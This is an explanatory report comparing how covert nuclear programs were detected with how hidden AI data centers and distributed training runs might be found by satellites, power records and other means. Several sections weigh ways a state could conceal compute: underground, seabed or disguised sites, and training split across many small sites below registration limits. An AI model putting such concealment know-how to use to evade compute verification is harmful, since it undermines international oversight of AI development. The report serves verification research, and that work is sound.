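A suspected second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which no inspector has entered, may have stayed hidden for longer. Researchers publicly identified it in 2018, although satellite images show its main building under construction in the early 2000s.

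### Natanz and Fordow

Iran started its centrifuge program in about 1985 and began building a large enrichment plant near Natanz in about 2000. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference but wrongly described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington then studied commercial satellite images, which showed large underground halls under construction, and concluded that it was an enrichment plant. American intelligence may already have known about the site.

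The construction was not clearly a breach of Iran's obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the rule that applied to Iran normally required a state to submit a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The clearer violation was at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran denied having used uranium there, and it renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. Many of the highly enriched particles on Iran's equipment turned out to have come from abroad with second-hand parts, so the particles exposed the undeclared tests but did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

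Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran appears to have started converting the site in about 2006. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant. Satellite images showed tunnelling, which could have served many military purposes. Western officials said they had combined several kinds of intelligence, but did not say publicly which came first. The plant's size was part of their case against Iran. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to keep a nuclear power station fuelled but enough to make a bomb's worth of uranium in a year.

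### Syria and Libya

Syria started building its reactor at al Kibar in about 2001, six years before the United States identified it. After Israel bombed the reactor, Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found particles of processed natural uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

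Libya restarted its centrifuge program in about 1995 and bought almost everything from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. American and British agencies got sources inside the network. In October 2003, officials diverted a ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its program that December. The parts were the physical evidence, because Libya had no working enrichment plant whose emissions could be detected.

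### How long did the programs stay hidden?

The table lists whole enrichment programs separately from individual plants, because a state can work on centrifuges in small workshops for many years before it builds a hall to put them in.

| Program or plant | Work began | Recognised | Years hidden | Physical evidence | What led outsiders to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enrichment programs** | | | | | |
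| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Dust on clothing, calutron parts | War, a defector, inspections |
| North Korea | Late 1990s | 2002 | About 5 | Centrifuge materials | Purchases |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Construction site, later dust | Opposition group |
| Libya | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Seized centrifuge parts | Sources in the supply network |
| **Centrifuge plants** | | | | | |
| Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Underground halls | Opposition group |
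| Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Tunnelling | Several kinds of intelligence |
| Yongbyon hall | 2009 | 2010 | Under 2 | None before the visit | North Korea showed it |
| **Plutonium plants** | | | | | |
| Yongbyon reactor | 1980 | 1982 | 2 | Building | Satellite images |
| Undeclared reprocessing at Yongbyon | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Dust and waste | Inspectors' samples |
| Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Building | A tip, then photographs |

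The physics suggests that outsiders should find reactors and reprocessing plants sooner than centrifuges. They did if we count from the first enrichment work, since the four enrichment programs stayed hidden for five to 17 years and the plutonium plants for two to six. But if we count from the start of construction, as we do for the reactors, the three centrifuge plants stayed hidden no longer than the plutonium plants. These figures also make detection look more successful than it was, because North Korea chose to reveal its centrifuge hall and the table omits Kangson. If Kangson is an enrichment plant, it went about 15 years without public exposure.

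Al Kibar was not yet giving off heat, and Iran designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges, so it lacked the advantages of a small plant. The table's ten rows, several of which overlap, are too few for a firm conclusion about which kind of plant stays hidden longer.

Buildings or dust provided the first lead in only two rows of the table, both about North Korea's plutonium. Purchases provided the first lead on North Korea's enrichment program, and the first leads on Libya's came from both purchases and informers. At Natanz and al Kibar, a person supplied the information that revealed the site's purpose or importance, and analysts could then check it against physical evidence. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone first found a centrifuge plant through its heat, electricity use or emissions.

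Physical signatures still matter. An exile group's claim about Natanz would have been easy to dismiss if there had not been a large construction site there. Most governments also want confirmation before they act on a tip, and an unconfirmed tip can be badly misleading.

### False alarms

In 1998, American analysts found a large underground excavation near the village of Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, and the analysts feared that it was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, after months of negotiation and alongside a large delivery of food aid. The team found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for the kind of reactor or reprocessing plant the analysts had feared. A second visit a year later found no change.

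Many activities involve digging, and North Korea has tunnels for all sorts of military purposes. The visit settled the question within days, after satellites had left it open for months, but it was possible only because North Korea agreed to it.

The alarm over Iraq had far worse consequences. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. Much of their argument depended on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. Reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger relied partly on forged documents.

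Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited the suspect sites. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators then confirmed that the program had ended in 1991. The inspectors were right, but the governments that had decided on war did not accept their finding. Iraq had succeeded in hiding its program in the 1980s, which made those governments less willing to believe that a lack of evidence meant there was no program.

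### Do intelligence agencies overestimate or underestimate?

Researchers who have counted the errors disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. The 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation* examined American assessments of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who later published a study of these misestimates with Adam Mount, counted nine overestimates among 16 countries. The nine included Libya, North Korea and Iran.

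Alex Bollfrass, a Harvard researcher, reached almost the opposite conclusion after searching government archives. He compared how American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He calculates in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, and he regards the Iraq error of 2003 as a major exception.

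Part of the disagreement may come from what each researcher counted. Montgomery counted countries, whereas Bollfrass calculated a share of individual estimates, many of which can concern the same country. An agency could be right about a country's reactors and purchases year after year and still expect its first bomb too early. The two researchers also cover different periods. But they also disagree about North Korea, which Montgomery lists as an overestimate and Bollfrass as an underestimate.

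Neither count is a detection rate, because an agency can know that a program exists and misjudge its progress, as often happened, or rightly suspect a country without knowing where its plants are. American analysts suspected Iraq, Iran and Libya long before they understood what each was building. In early 2014 a Pentagon advisory board still concluded that the abilities needed to find hidden plants are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

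Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programs, but more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who check only the accounts of declared plants make secret work harder to conceal. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes it more likely that others will detect a weapons program alongside it. This is a reason to expect better inspection rules to help even when they do not lead inspectors directly to a secret site.

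### What the Additional Protocol changed

Under the older inspection system, the IAEA could demand a special inspection away from declared plants, but doing so amounted to an accusation. North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed how little the agency could do if a state said no. According to Baker, the Additional Protocol makes visits to suspect sites much easier politically.

A state with a protocol in force has to report its uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, research on making nuclear fuel, the use of every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these reports with one another and with satellite images. They can ask to visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site it belongs to, and they can take swipe samples there. At Tuwaitha, inspectors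 could have used these powers to enter the neighbouring buildings.

Under the protocol, inspectors can visit an undeclared location away from a nuclear site only to resolve a specific question, and the state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets. They still rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know which location to ask about, so the protocol helps them follow up leads more than it helps them find new ones.

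A separate reform requires states to submit a new plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. Under this rule, Iran would already have been in violation when Natanz was half-built. Iran accepted the rule in 2003, later said it had gone back to the older version, and then revealed Fordow. The IAEA rejected Iran's claim that it could change the rule on its own. Iran stopped applying the rule again in February 2021, and the IAEA says Iran is now the only state with significant nuclear activities and full safeguards that does not apply it.

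States can also stop applying the protocol. Iran never ratified it, but applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again under a later agreement until February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity in the country.

### Where is Iran's enriched uranium now?

Iran also shows how inspectors can lose track of material they once knew well. When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent uranium-235. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from earlier operating records. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium,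 most of it at much lower levels, was almost 9.9 tonnes.

Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program before the strikes. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent mattered because, by the standard formula for separative work, about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade (90 percent) was already done. A secret plant for the last step could therefore be far smaller than one that starts with natural uranium, with correspondingly weaker signatures.

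The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had since returned and, by November 2025, had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. They had not regained access to the bombed sites or the enriched uranium. Iran then ended its September inspection arrangement with the agency. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped verification again.

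Since those attacks, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. They went there in early June and again in mid-September, which was the most recent inspection according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Bushehr's fuel is enriched to only 4.5 percent, so these visits do not account for the uranium enriched to 60 percent. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

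The agency says it cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It cannot say whether enrichment has stopped. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, well before the strikes. A state that still has spare machines could set them up somewhere new, and inspectors would have no reliable count to show that any were missing.

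On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency acknowledged that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

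The same tunnels probably hold much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount was there. The agency had records of stored material from before the strikes, and in February it reported seeing regular vehicle traffic near the entrance in commercial satellite images. Such images can show vehicles coming and going, but not what they carry. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the entire 440.9 kilograms would take up only about 130 litres, less than a full bathtub, although safe storage requires many separate containers.

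*Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that in June Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining access points around its uranium. American intelligence sources thought this could help Iran claim that it could not reach the material. The sealed tunnels make it harder to remove any uranium still inside without being noticed, and harder for inspectors to check whether it is there.

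Even with full access, inspectors would not immediately know as much as they once did. They would have to measure what is left and compare it with the records from June 2025. If some containers burst or lie under rubble, part of the stock may be impossible to recover, and inspectors would have to distinguish uranium lost in the bombing from uranium that someone took away. That would be a much bigger problem than the eight kilograms of uncertainty in the original estimate.

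In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program.

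## How large must a hidden AI data center be before satellites can find it?

Some researchers think satellites can reliably find data centers that use about 10 megawatts or more, provided nobody is trying to hide them. The limit for a deliberately hidden site is probably higher, but nobody has measured it. Ten thousand H100 chips need at least 10 megawatts, more than three hundred times as much power as the centrifuges that enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year, so a data center of that size would give off much more heat than a centrifuge plant. Governments searching for hidden data centers would probably start with satellites, which can photograph a site without anyone's permission. The IAEA, for example, can still see vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan in satellite images, even though its inspectors cannot go there.

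### What a large data center looks like from above

Researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that catalogues large AI data centers, look first for cooling equipment, most of which has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in other data centers. Blowing air over the chips can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Some sites release the heat through cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates beneath a few very large fans. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans on top.

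The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other features an analyst can look for. The main halls are the largest buildings in the area and usually have flat, pale roofs. The substation, which takes power from the grid, is typically a grey lot full of transformers and metal frames, but it may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the halls and have no fans. If the site has its own gas turbines, they are larger than the generators and have round exhaust stacks. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Many factories also have a substation or a row of generators, so analysts look for a combination of features.

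Some details are visible only during construction. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install cooling and electrical equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer cabinets the hall will hold. Most projects take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, which gives satellites many chances to photograph them. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days.

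Once the chips are running, infrared sensors can pick up their waste heat. SatVu, which operates thermal imaging satellites, says one of its images of a large American data center showed which parts were active and which were dormant. Its newest satellite, in orbit since March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips and cooling never stop. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data center from an ordinary one, and think it may be hard to tell either from other industrial buildings.

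### From cooling fans to chip numbers

Epoch AI's researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power, and the power to estimate its chips. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, they identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

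number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the servers and network. If the researchers don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers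 at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits help catch such mistakes. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers used six sources, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

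Even an exact figure for a site's power leaves its computing capacity uncertain, because some chips are much more efficient than others. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has about 1,019,000 H100e and that its computing equipment needs 824 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply 2.1 kilowatts per H100e at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. An analyst who assumed the wrong kind of chip could therefore misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

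### How much of the world's AI compute has Epoch AI found?

When the catalogue opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of all the AI computing capacity manufacturers had delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the catalogue's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 percent. The catalogue now has 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment in total. According to Epoch AI, the largest, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, about a hundred times the 10-megawatt limit.

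Neither percentage is a detection rate, because nobody was trying to hide these sites. 404 Media's article about the project, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, uses "hidden" loosely. Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, they read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. A state running a covert program would not announce where it was building, and it could avoid a familiar design.

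The missing 54 percent is not necessarily hard to find either, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are American. But Epoch AI warns that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity.

### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

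The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with what data center owners had claimed. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones. In both cases, the images worked well for checking a declaration.

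Images are less useful for testing whether a declaration is complete. The report, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes them as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and even these may look too generic to identify if the analyst doesn't already know where they are. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, before Khazna had announced anything, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, with nothing to indicate a data center. Recent high-resolution images can also cost several thousand dollars each, so searching a whole country is expensive for researchers, though governments with their own satellites don't have this problem.

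### Where does the 10-megawatt limit come from?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably find unconcealed data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100 equivalents. They expect detection to become much harder below that size.

The minimum detectable size matters because dangerous models may require fewer chips as training methods improve. An agreement would have to prevent the misuse of chips in monitored data centers, keep newly made chips from going anywhere else, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Inspectors can watch chips at known locations whether a violation takes a thousand chips or a million, and new chips are fairly easy to track because only a handful of companies can make them. But a search relies on visible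 features that disappear as sites get smaller.

A data center with 10,000 H100e takes up only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd. A data center with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, which many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. One with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container and uses a kind of air-conditioning unit that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

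Koopmanschap and Barten rate each physical detection method for data centers of four sizes, first assuming that nobody is hiding the site and then assuming that a state is actively concealing it.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No concealment** | | | | |
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
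| Power monitoring | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| **Active concealment** | | | | |
| Satellites | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace, and power monitoring needs the help of its utilities. Informers, building permits and sales records may still help a little with a site as small as 100 H100e if nobody is hiding anything, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

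Concealment therefore raises the detection limit at least tenfold. At 10,000 H100e all three physical methods fail, and at 100,000 they only partly work. These ratings are judgements, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain. They think hiding 100,000 H100e in one place would be difficult but can't rule it out. Production figures don't rule it out either, because on the order of a million AI chips have no known owner.

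The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. It recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

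A real search would also produce false alarms that someone would have to investigate. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists still regards automated detection of data centers as mainly conceptual, because it is hard to distinguish data centers systematically from other industrial buildings.

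The conversion from megawatts to chips is also approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per H100, while Parshall's figure for sixteen H100s works out at 1.6 kilowatts each with cooling. Ten megawatts would run about 10,000 H100s at the first rate, but only about 6,000 at the second. If satellites can't find sites below 10 megawatts, the computing capacity that fits into such a site will grow as each generation of chips becomes more efficient.

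On Parshall's assumptions, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take four years on 10,000 H100e and about five months on 100,000. A single site near the limit of satellite detection would therefore be slow, but some proposed agreements would ban even smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to ban clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e, and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to ban those above 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 5,000. Both proposals would also require licences for clusters above a hundredth of those sizes. Satellites might help enforce Aguirre's ban, but they could not reliably enforce the other ban or either licensing rule.

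### Underground data centers and buried centrifuge halls

Underground data centers already exist. The Swedish company Bahnhof runs one in a civil defence bunker from 1943 and is building another in an old bunker beneath Gothenburg, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider mines and excavated caverns a much easier choice for a covert program than the seabed, because technicians can still reach the equipment.

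Iran's mountain plant at Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. By the National Academies' ratio, they would need about 3,000 square meters and 90 kilowatts. A data center with 10,000 H100e would fit in the same space but would have to shed more than a hundred times as much heat as the centrifuges. One with 100,000 H100e would produce at least six times as much heat as a reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year.

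Rock can hide the computers, but their heat still has to leave through air or water, and their electricity has to come from the grid or generators. This makes a large underground data center more like a buried reactor than a buried centrifuge hall. The comparison is weaker for data centers near the smallest size satellites can find, because a 10-megawatt site gives off less than half as much heat as the reactor, and many legal mines and factories give off as much as that site.

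Digging is the other signature, although analysts can misjudge what a tunnel is for, as they did at Kumchang-ri. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can already detect underground construction in several ways. Instruments can also pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. The instruments have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

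### Data centers inside other buildings

Teague and colleagues think it would be easier still to put a data center in an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff would attract little attention, and there would be hardly any new construction to photograph. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants already use a lot of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centers even more, since they too are full of computers that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

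Some legal AI data centers already lack the main visual clue, obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard buildings have this design and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, according to Epoch AI. A building with that many chips probably needs more than 10 megawatts, so analysts can't always rely on cooling equipment even above the supposed limit. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each cabinet.

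A state could also hide chips inside a data center that it has declared. Satellites would be little help there, because a declared data center is expected to have cooling equipment and a power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check such buildings for hidden rooms.

### A training cluster on the seabed

Underwater data centers are sealed capsules that use the sea for cooling and get power and data through a cable from the shore. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, and fewer than 1 percent of its servers failed. The Chinese company Highlander now runs a few commercial capsules off the island of Hainan. Baker and colleagues list underwater sites among those that would be hard to find through inspections or satellite images.

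Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e underwater. The chips alone would need about 70 megawatts. Servers and network equipment would raise this to around 150, and denser hardware might bring it to 200. At 2 megawatts per capsule, which is more than any independently verified underwater site has used, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

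Powering and cooling a data center in sealed capsules on the seabed seems feasible, but repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they couldn't do inside a sealed capsule. A state would need a great deal of spare equipment, and training would still take much longer.

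Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat. To estimate how much the water would warm up, Teague and colleagues divide the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

If a cluster 100 meters wide released 200 megawatts of heat into the sea, and the heat mixed through 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the warming to 0.3 °C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and currents along most open coasts are faster. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be easier to detect. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released its heat at a single point on the surface.

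Sound would be slightly more useful. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so the device would usually have to be inside them. The American network for detecting submarines relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over long distances, so it would not work well in coastal water 35 meters deep. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency, so identifying the source would probably require an underwater drone with sonar. An agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly, and a state that refused them would arouse suspicion.

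Teague and colleagues consider construction the most exposed phase. Radar and ordinary cameras can't detect a capsule 30 meters underwater, but they can detect the work of putting it there. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards with experience of such pressure-resistant hulls are few and well known. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that a cluster of this size would need. Ships normally broadcast their position, and analysts can compare these signals with radar images to find any that have switched off their transmitters.

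A cable would not reveal the cluster if the state had laid it before monitoring began or passed it off as ordinary commercial work. Repairs could later reveal the cluster, because ships would have to keep returning to an area of sea where the state had declared nothing.

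## Can electricity use reveal training spread over many small sites?

Electricity records could probably help expose a very large training run, even one split among hundreds of small sites, if inspectors can trust the records. They would help less against smaller runs, and very little against a government that falsified its own grid data. Electricity records matter because satellites can't reliably find sites below about 10 megawatts. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) expected that sites small enough to avoid registration would also escape thermal and electrical detection. Parshall tested the electrical part of that claim with data on American buildings and power lines.

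### How separate islands train one model

Conventional training requires exchanging updates after every batch of data, which is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would take 5,000 years to train that way.

Many distributed runs therefore use DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) or a variant of it. All the islands start a round with identical copies of the model and train them separately for a fixed number of steps, each on its own share of the data. Each island then calculates how its copy differs from the one it started with, compresses the difference and sends it out. The islands average these differences, apply the result to the starting copy, and begin the next round with the updated model.

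*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using this approach to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The islands trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Each island sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and rounded each one to two bits, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. It kept a record of what it had left out and carried most of that over to the next update.

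### What splitting a run costs

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wrote the draft agreement that would leave clusters below 16 H100e unregistered. To estimate how much computation a developer would waste by splitting a run, Rahman built a simulator that multiplies three factors:

efficiency = effect of infrequent updates × effect of compression × effect of divergence

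Infrequent updates waste about 2 to 10 percent of the computation, and compression wastes about 1 percent. Divergence usually wastes much more. Copies of the model learn from different data and drift apart, so averaging their changes improves the model less than the same work would in a single data center. The efficiency factor for divergence ranges from 0.9 down to 0.15, and it falls as the developer adds islands.

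Memory is a further constraint. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. To put more computation into a model of that size, a developer has to train it on more data, with diminishing benefit. The developer could instead divide one copy of the model among several islands, but the islands would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and compressing those results also harms the model.

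Rahman looked for the cheapest equipment that could complete training runs of various sizes within two years. Each site had at most 16 H100e and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. The table's last column gives the size of an efficient data-center run that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of run after efficiency losses (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
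|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The training run in the first row reaches the size above which the draft agreement would ban training. The second reaches the size at which the European Union requires safety evaluations, and the last reaches the threshold in California's law. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training without registering any site.

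However, going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs more than 120 times as much and produces a model worth only about three times as much efficient computation. Rahman thinks this measure penalizes slightly undersized models too heavily, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to use. The larger figures are also uncertain because Rahman extrapolates the simulator's efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to up to 250 times that number.

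A faster connection would make it cheaper to split training across sites. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost $13 million at one gigabit per second, compared with $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But Rahman rejects a cap on internet speeds because it would have to be far below what ordinary households already get.

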